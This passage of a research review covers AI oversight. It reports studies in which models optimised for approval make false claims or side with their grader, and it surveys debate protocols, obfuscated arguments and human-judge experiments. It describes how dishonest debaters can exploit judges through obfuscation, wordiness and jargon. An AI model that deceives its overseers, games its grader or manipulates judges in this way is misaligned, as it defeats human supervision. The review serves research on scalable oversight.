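The models lied more as they won more, but they were already lying heavily when they almost never won. Before any revision, every model made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its sessions. Explicit permission to deceive made false claims more frequent without clearly helping the models win. The agents presumably also learned other things about bidding from the first session, such as how to address the client's requirements, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those lessons from the effect of lying.

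Ying and colleagues also told some agents to look for honest strategies. Agents given this guidance could also win, and Gemini won every contract that way. But by the study's count, Gemini and Kimi then made more than five false claims a session, compared with under four without guidance, although a smaller share of their turns contained one. Ying and colleagues treat this count as a measure of rhetorical effort. If the count is taken literally, the "honest" agents were not honest, so the results are weak evidence of how well real honesty would have done.

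The researchers mainly argue that deception transfers better than honesty to new scenarios. They took strategies developed in one scenario and applied them to nine others. Deceptive strategies won in all nine for Gemini and Qwen, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won in 67%, presumably six of nine. This makes sense, because claiming whatever the client asks for works anywhere, while an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can do. But a difference of three scenarios is weak evidence for a general rule. The bidding also ended when the contract was signed, so clients never found out that work was late and bidders had no reputation to lose.

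### Siding with the grader

A model that does what its users want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards usually behave alike, because developers try to make graders reward what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI made the two conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which one it did.

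Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened a general tendency to pursue whatever gets rewarded, as well as the intended skills. The experiment followed only one training run. Released models also go through safety training, which might weaken the tendency or merely make it harder to see.

If models do tend to work out what their current judge rewards, a judge's blind spots become more dangerous. A model that has learned a few popular habits, such as writing long answers or using bold text, will repeat them for every judge. A model that adapts to its judge can write shorter answers for someone who dislikes long ones, but it can also take advantage of someone who never checks the sources.

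### What simulated judges leave out

Only two of these four studies showed outputs to people, and neither trained a model on those people's verdicts. Wen and colleagues measured the damage directly, because their participants were the people the wrong answers fooled. In *Moloch's Bargain*, people confirmed that the sales pitches were persuasive, but the study didn't test whether an audience of real people would have taught the models to make false claims. *Evolving Deception* used a model as the client throughout, and human annotators only checked the automatic measurements. Højmark and colleagues studied how models responded to beliefs about a grader, not to a person's verdicts.

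A simulated audience could exaggerate the problem. GPT-4o-mini sees only the message, while El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and can penalize made-up claims, which might discourage the model from making more of them. A simulated audience may also have tastes that people don't share, such as a preference for text that resembles its own. How the simulated listeners are described can also make a large difference. False claims in Qwen's posts almost tripled when the listeners had life stories, but rose by 77% when they had only an age, education and income.

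It could also understate the problem. People get tired, feel flattered and return to a source that agrees with them, and a model trained on their verdicts for months would have far longer to find such weaknesses than one trained once on a thousand products. Wen and colleagues' result is the best evidence that real judges can be misled this way, but their judges had only a few minutes and nobody to point out an invented quotation or a missing test. An opponent that wins by exposing flaws would have a strong incentive to point them out.

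## How is debate supposed to help a weaker judge?

Debate provides such an opponent in the form of a second AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with five steps:

1. Two AI systems read the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A person reads the exchange and picks the system that gave more true and useful information.
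5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

Suppose two debaters, usually named Alice and Bob in the literature, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which puts her ahead. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped earlier might have been just as confident in the wrong answer.

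Neither side has to defend an assigned answer, and both may give the same one, so the rules don't force either side to lie. Developers need the debates only during training. Once Alice has learned to give answers that survive Bob's objections, users can read Alice's answer without a debate.

### Following one line of play

The idea of debate comes partly from Go. A beginner can't tell whether a move that AlphaZero suggests is good. But two copies of AlphaZero can play out the game from that move, and even a beginner can count the score at the end. A full explanation of why the move is good would be a tree that branches at every possible reply, which is too large for anyone to read. One game is a single path through that tree. If both players are strong, each steers towards positions that expose the other's mistakes, so the result is evidence about the whole tree.

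Arguments branch in a similar way, because each claim rests on several others. The debaters pursue only the claim in dispute. For this to work, one refuted point must lose the debate, even if the loser's other points were good. Irving and colleagues note that human judges may find this rule unnatural, particularly when the unrefuted points are emotionally convincing.

Their example of narrowing a dispute uses prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. Alice must split the range in two and give a count for each half. Bob points to the half with the wrong count, Alice splits that half, and they continue:

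| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits the count |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 95–97, 0 in 98–100 |
| 95–97 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 95–96, 1 at 97 |
| 95–96 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 95, 0 at 96 |

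Alice has now claimed that 95 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 5 × 19. The judge did seven additions and checked one number, without ever counting the primes. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but at least one half would still have had a false count at every split, because the two counts must add up to the total. For primes up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough. If Alice had said 25 and split it honestly, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

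The same thing can happen in ordinary language. Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob says one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes a step that calls an outside library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

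### What perfect play could settle

How much a judge could decide this way depends on how well the debaters play. Irving and colleagues worked out the answer for perfect debaters and a judge that is a computer program running in polynomial time. The number of steps such a program takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes impractical because each extra symbol in the question doubles the number of steps.

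With one statement from Alice and one reply from Bob, Alice can win if

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Here *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's statement, *y* is Bob's reply, and *H* is the judge's program, which returns 1 when Alice wins. In words, Alice has some statement that wins against every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" and "for every reply", and extends what the judge can settle:

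| Statements before the verdict | What the judge can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| One | Questions whose answer the judge can check once somebody supplies the evidence | NP |
| Two | Questions where the evidence must also survive any one reply | Σ₂P |
| Any number up to a fixed power of *n* | Questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

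PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited, and counting the items in an exponentially large collection when each item is easy to check. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The theorem shows what is possible in principle. Its debaters have unlimited computing power, and a mathematician can choose the judge's program to suit each problem, whereas a developer has to work with human judges as they are. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect any practical system to solve every problem in PSPACE.

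### An experiment with six pixels

"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a small version of the game played with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and each claimed it showed a particular digit. One had to be honest and the other had to lie. They took turns revealing one pixel to the judge until four or six were showing. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debaters chose each pixel by searching thousands of possible continuations.

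| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, liar free to change the claim | With debate, liar bound to one claim |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one false digit at the start accounted for about two thirds of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. For the last column, the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and credited the liar if any of them worked, which made the test strict. But the test was also easy in one way, because a debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them, whereas a debater using words can invent evidence.

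The comparison was also with random pixels rather than pixels chosen by a single system, so it doesn't isolate the value of an opponent. The successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained some ink, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and the systems might learn that strategy through self-play. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether the assumption holds in a given setting, and they list several ways it might fail.

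Debate can fail if the judge already believes something false and rejects a correct rebuttal. It can also fail if one debater is so much stronger than the other that the weaker one can't see the stronger one's error, although using the same model for both sides should prevent this. Training may also cycle. Once both debaters become honest, they no longer encounter lies and may forget how to expose them, so the first to start lying again wins.

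Predictions raise a further problem. Suppose Alice defends a business plan by describing how the next ten months will go, and for each month picks a favourable event with an even chance of happening. Each month looks plausible on its own, but the whole story has about one chance in a thousand of coming true. Narrowing the dispute to one month doesn't help Bob. He could describe an equally plausible story that ends badly, but that reply would work just as well against a fair forecast. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

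Some true answers also take too long to defend. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a simplified debate in which the two sides reveal facts one at a time. One example is a claim that is true only if 20 independent conditions all hold, each with a 50% chance. After the honest side has shown that 18 of them hold, a judge who reasons correctly still gives the claim only a 25% chance. In other cases, the verdict can keep reversing until the last fact is revealed, so a dishonest debater can stall until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression.

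### Obfuscated arguments

The most serious objection to debate is that some arguments contain an error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano, who were trying to make debate work, described these "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update* (2020), which reports tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found no remedy for them, though they did find ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made a vague claim and later gave it whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

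Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, picks some number *X*, and argues that it has no prime factor below *X* and none above. Bob knows that one of the two statements must be false, but can't say which without learning where the factors lie, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Alice can then split either range again. Bob won the dispute over primes up to 100 because Bob could tell which half was wrong.

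Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments were more troubling. To build one, a dishonest debater picks a claim that would support the main answer if it were true, and that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds of this, the false answer rests on dozens of reasonable-sounding claims, and even the debater doesn't know which of them are false.

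Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks much the same, because in both cases nearly every step the judge checks is right and the opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Honest arguments were long in practice, and Barnes and Christiano show two that had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a final claim.

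They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to hold despite a few. That excludes much of what experts know. A doctor or engineer may have good reason to be confident from long experience but have no argument that a layperson could check step by step. In terms of the 2018 theorem, limiting the debaters to realistic computing power reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to the class MA, which is NP with a checker that may use random choices.

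### Writing the whole argument out

One reply, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. Bob can find the error by going through the steps, so Alice can't hide it. The paper treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions, and aims to ask it as few as possible.

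Under these rules the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions for the judge also stays fixed as the task grows. In one of the paper's examples, a long legal contract where a misplaced comma can cost millions, the judge would read only a few sentences, however long the contract was. The method can also handle judgments that vary by chance.

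The drawback, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, is that a computation that is short for an AI system may become impossibly long in a form that people can check. If a model's reasoning takes 10,000 steps and the length of the human version grows with the square of that number, Alice has to write 100 million steps.

A later paper asks how much of such a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call this debate query complexity and measure it in bits, or single yes-or-no values. If the answer comes from a computation with *s* elementary steps, each with two inputs, the judge needs at most

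$$\log_2 s + 3$$

For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty identify the step Bob disputes, two are the inputs to that step, and one is the result Alice wrote down. For a billion steps, the judge reads 33 bits. The judge can't read many fewer, since an answer that depends on all *n* bits of a question requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits.

These numbers are very small, but they include only what the judge reads, not what the debaters write. The theorem also assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never errs. A person checking one clause of a contract has to understand the definitions the clause relies on, which requires reading far more than three bits.

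### Putting odds on each step

Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of the original game, in which the debaters expand only the part in dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but change Bob's task. Bob no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
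3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, for higher stakes each time, until the judge can settle the last one directly.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability is, but only if she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose Alice's argument has five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 20% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's figure is off by 20 percentage points. If she splits that subclaim into five equally obscure parts, Bob spreads the 20% over them and is off by only 4 points on each. Alice gains little, and Bob can reject the argument without knowing which subclaim is false.

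The difficulty is that Bob can cast the same doubt on a correct argument. Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only under two conditions. She must know the answers to her own subclaims, and the argument must be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, then

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

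and a small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. If a proof has 100 steps and fails when any one of them is wrong, ρ = 100.

Bob can defeat a false claim without either condition. When they don't hold, the protocol rejects good arguments along with bad ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe. To meet the conditions for software, Alice would have to supply enough tests that the code looks sound even if a few of them prove nothing.

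The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob also needs more computing than Alice, and the proven bound on how much more includes a factor of 8 for every subclaim in a step. These factors multiply to about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in how the original main theorem defined stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

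In October 2026 the same three researchers and a colleague published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to contest. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting must then be misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie by picking one of those papers at random. Eleven picks would catch it about 96% of the time. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority, and Bob can win by pointing that out.

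Longer arguments take more debates to check. If the papers' claims rest on other claims, and those on others again, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one debate falls to 1/4³, or one in 64. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 190 debates, which is still far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom level if each claim rests on 99 others. Honest play is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does, and the guarantee covers every individual question.

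Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can need substantially fewer checks if it treats human judgment as a box that only answers questions. This mathematical result puts the limit close to where Barnes and Christiano put it in 2020. Protocols still can't handle a long argument that fails if any step is wrong, unless someone finds a useful regularity in how people judge.

If only robust arguments qualify, an opponent may not be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single system proves its result to the judge, who checks a sample of the human judgments behind it. If the result would survive errors in 5% of those judgments, the number of checks is a fixed multiple of 20, regardless of the total number of judgments. But the computation must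 be specified exactly in advance, while in debate Alice can decide how to break up a claim as the argument proceeds. That flexibility matters for questions that nobody knows how to turn into a fixed procedure.

### Debaters who have to learn

All of these proofs concern how well debaters can play, and cover little of how they learn to play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) starts with debaters who don't yet know what convinces the judge. Each round consists of a new question, an answer, a debate and a verdict, and the debaters never see the correct answer.

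In this setting, debaters who compete can learn less than debaters who cooperate. In one constructed example, the debaters know the right answer to every question but one. The argument that secures the right verdict differs from question to question, though, and Alice can only guess it. If she guesses wrong, Bob can lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Even when both debaters keep their own avoidable losses as low as possible, they can end up with wrong answers in half of all rounds, whereas two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

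The serious drawback of cooperation is that both debaters must already want the right answer. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both sides for honesty but rejected the idea because two systems could agree on the same lie. The example is also a worst case, so it doesn't show how often real debaters would get stuck.

The results on mistaken verdicts are a more direct warning. Suppose that cooperating debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge is wrong *k* times, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add only a little more than *k* mistakes. Human judges will sometimes be wrong, so their error rate matters a great deal.

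### Predicting the judge's final opinion

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary. The predictor estimates what a person will think of a claim by the end of the process. The adversary then shows the person whatever will move their opinion furthest from that estimate. For example, the predictor might estimate that the person will give the claim an 80% chance, and the adversary might find a fact that lowers the person's figure to 30%. The predictor then has to take that fact into account, and the adversary looks for another. When the predictions stop changing, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

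The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. A trader who could influence the event would profit most by moving its probability far from the current price, so a stable price suggests that nobody can still move it. The adversary must care only about its next move. Otherwise it could release evidence in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger considers this kind of short-sightedness easier to verify than the kind that debate requires, where a system must ignore everything beyond the present debate.

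A stable opinion may still be wrong, since the last argument that changed the person's mind may be false. Another objection, raised in a comment on the proposal, is that market making can verify less than debate. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and a person can add only two at a time. In a debate, Alice states the total for each half, Bob picks the half whose total is wrong, and ten splits are enough to settle the question. In market making, the adversary can't use totals for each half because the person has no reason to believe them, so it would need about a thousand separate arguments. In the terms of the 2018 theorem, market making can answer only questions in NP.

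Hubinger answered that the adversary could cite the predictor's own estimates for the two halves, so the person would only have to do one addition. But the person would rely on estimates they can't check, and those estimates could support each other in a circle. The predictor might give 2 + 5 = 8 as the reason that 8 − 5 = 2, and 8 − 5 = 2 as the reason that 2 + 5 = 8. Sums can avoid this because each half is a smaller problem than the whole, but many questions have no obvious smaller version. In a debate, Bob could point out the circle if it was short enough to fit into the exchange.

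## How well do people judge AI debates?

Most proofs about debate assume a judge who rarely or never errs. Only experiments can show whether people are accurate enough to meet that assumption. To count judges' mistakes, researchers need questions with known answers that the judges can't look up. Several groups have used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. On its hardest questions, most readers given 45 seconds with the story choose a wrong answer, while readers with unlimited time choose the right one.

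### Arguments that didn't help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and both picked out short passages as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. They saw only the story for some questions, the story and the passages for others, and the story, the passages and both arguments for the rest. The workers did best when they saw the passages without the arguments.

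Neither writer responded to the other, so this was hardly a debate. The group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, where Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed five minutes for each judgment. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and the passages, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. They abstained in 7–8% of cases. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they give no sign that debate helped.

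In both experiments, the judges could look at the story themselves. A judge with five minutes, the full text and the key passages may have had little left to learn from two people arguing about it.

### Taking the story away

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the debaters read the story but not the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn a debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, and decided after each round whether to continue. The judge's score was

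$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. Giving the right answer 90% after two more rounds scores −0.25, but giving it 10% scores −3.42, so bluffing is expensive.

The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time, and the judge had to decide whether to believe them. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent would have had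 every reason to quote.

Judges of consultancies scored −1.24 on average, so they would have done better to answer 50% at the start and stop there. Judges of debates averaged −0.89.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations, and it defended wrong answers poorly. Judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

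With better AI debaters, people again judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing one. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21 who agreed well with other judges and explained their verdicts well. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting them ask the debaters questions made no difference.

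| Study | Who argued | Could the judge read the story? | Debate | Consultancy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Freelance writers | For five minutes | 72.2% | – | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | Students and researchers | No | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No | 88% | 78% | 60% |

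Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, this time with models as judges. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants, however, led judges to the wrong answer more often. This is some of the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for stories with quotations. The researchers did not train the debaters to win. Persuasiveness depended mostly on which model was arguing, and partly on how the researchers selected or revised its arguments.

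### What the hidden text contributes

A judge who cannot see the story knows almost nothing about it at first, so nearly anything the debaters reveal helps. The software also verifies quotations, which lets an honest debater prove a point that the judge could not otherwise check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

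Some real tasks resemble this. For example, two systems might argue over a thousand-page contract and quote the clauses that matter. But when an engineer knows more than a client, it is usually because the engineer reasons better about the same facts, not because the engineer has a document the client hasn't seen. The engineer can't prove that reasoning is right by quoting a passage.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate with and without hidden text in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using only models as judges. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate without hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model. Debate did beat consultancy,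 but that is an easier comparison, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, while nobody tries to mislead a judge working alone. The results are only indirect evidence about people, because models have usually had a lot of training in answering questions and little in judging debates.

### Judges with opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on contested claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which people are more likely to have strong feelings about than the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues' *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), some of the human judges held mainstream views and others were sceptics, and Rahman's team gave model judges personas to mirror both groups. Debate beat consultancy here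 too, and the model judges with these personas were more accurate than the human judges.

In a study published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects on which people have an opinion but rarely know much. In one example, a person first said whether anyone had ever built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The person then chose between a true statement, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and a false one, that it paid for research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over the statements for three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn, and the person chose again. The debater on the wrong side could be inventive, arguing against the flight ban that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

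A total of 507 people took part in five experiments. The judges had to decide which of two well-informed strangers to believe. They had no hidden story or verified quotations, and they were told not to look anything up.

Among the 92 people who watched a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who talked to a single consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet confidence rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, than after debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

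The nineteen switches against four are the most reliable part of this result. The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker, because the debate group happened to start worse than guessing and so had more room to improve. In groups of this size, chance could explain the gap between the final figures, 57.6% and 48.8%, as well as the gap between 57.6% and a coin toss. People whose general belief was wrong at the start improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more often than right.

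In another condition, people watched a debate and then answered a question about a related fact that the debaters hadn't discussed. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. This result was not statistically significant. If it held up, it would be encouraging, since judges who learn something from a debate should be able to use it elsewhere.

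### Models in the judge's chair

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to a range of models, all weaker than the debaters on general benchmarks:

| Model judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

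Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, answered most of the questions correctly without a debate, but fewer after two copies of a much stronger model debated them.

The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate and might be talked out of what they knew. To get judges who started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then helped some of them, most clearly Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false belief became less accurate, falling from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the models both to argue from the belief and to give it up for good reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model interpreted confusing instructions.

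Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change the judge's mind. The results with hidden text are consistent with this. However, a model's gain or loss from debate doesn't predict a person's, which is a problem for replacing slow human judges with cheap model ones during training.

### The colonel's pockets

In the other study from October 2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues looked at what happens when a debater tries to exploit the judge. They used four detective puzzles with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Each model spoke three times, and the judge read the debate but not the story.

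Each puzzle had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a trick, which makes 68 debates in all. There were four tricks:

- anchoring, in which the debater kept returning to the facts it had presented at the start
- wordiness
- professional-sounding jargon
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options

The researchers gave the tricks to the right side and the wrong side equally often. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

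In one puzzle, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. Marks in the carpet point to a guest in high heels, but a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets is also there. Only the colonel's accuser had been instructed to be wordy, and one judge blamed the colonel, saying this accuser had made "a more persuasive argument".

The side that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when it used a trick and 50% when its opponent did. Using a trick therefore shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, half of the difference (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness. With only about 75 judges per trick, none of these estimates was statistically significant by itself, so the study can't show which tricks work.

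The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers chose the debates. They showed each one to six models and kept it only if the trick had moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Otherwise they had the debate rewritten. The 8.6 points are therefore not the average effect of jargon, but they may be a fair estimate of its effect when a debater tests its arguments on a model judge and keeps whatever works, which is roughly how Khan and colleagues chose their debaters' arguments.

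Recognising the trick seemed to help. The 88 judges who could say afterwards which side had used a trick had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they were only 30% of the judges whose debate included a trick, and people who had watched a debate without one reported bias almost as often. Judges who were familiar with the trick used in their debate were no less likely to be swayed by it.

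Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which they read as an advantage for the first speaker. However, the speaking order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which that side went first may have been easier, and four stories are too few to separate the two explanations. In a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, where debaters took turns arguing moral or political questions before a model judge, the second speaker tended to win, perhaps because nobody could reply to the final argument. Having both sides write at the same time avoids any advantage from speaking order.

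### How far the two studies conflict

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to oversee AI, while Liu and colleagues conclude that human biases compromise it. They disagree mostly because they measured different things. Carro's group compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu's group compared debates with and without tricks, and did not ask judges for an opinion beforehand or test a consultant. Debate can move people towards the truth on average even if a trick moves them towards the debater who uses it.

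If both debaters use the same tricks, as two copies of one model probably would, the effects should largely cancel, making verdicts noisier but not slanted. The tricks do the most damage when only the dishonest side uses them. A shift of 8.6 points against the truth would cancel about half of the 16-point gain that Carro's group found, if the shift carried over from detective stories to science. Neither study tested whether it does.

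Liu and Khan got conflicting results on how well people judge debates. Even in the plain debates, Liu's judges picked the culprit only 37 times out of 72 (51%), about as often as if they had guessed, although the honest debater had the whole story to draw on. Khan's judges, who also couldn't see the story, were right 88% of the time. Khan's debaters could prove what the text said, which probably explains part of the gap. Liu's puzzles were also harder by design, since the wrong suspect was always the one that readers found most suspicious. Accuracy varied so much between the four stories (from 29% to 72% among judges who explained their choice) that a different four might have given a very different average.

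The studies also differ on whether confident judges are more accurate. When Carro's group counted only judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Khan and colleagues had also found confident judges more accurate, at 94% against 88% overall. But Liu's most confident judges, who rated themselves 6 or 7 out of 7, were right less than half the time. Confidence may be informative when judges know something about the subject or can see proof, but not when they have only a hunch. Until someone tests that, developers shouldn't rely on confidence to pick out the correct verdicts.

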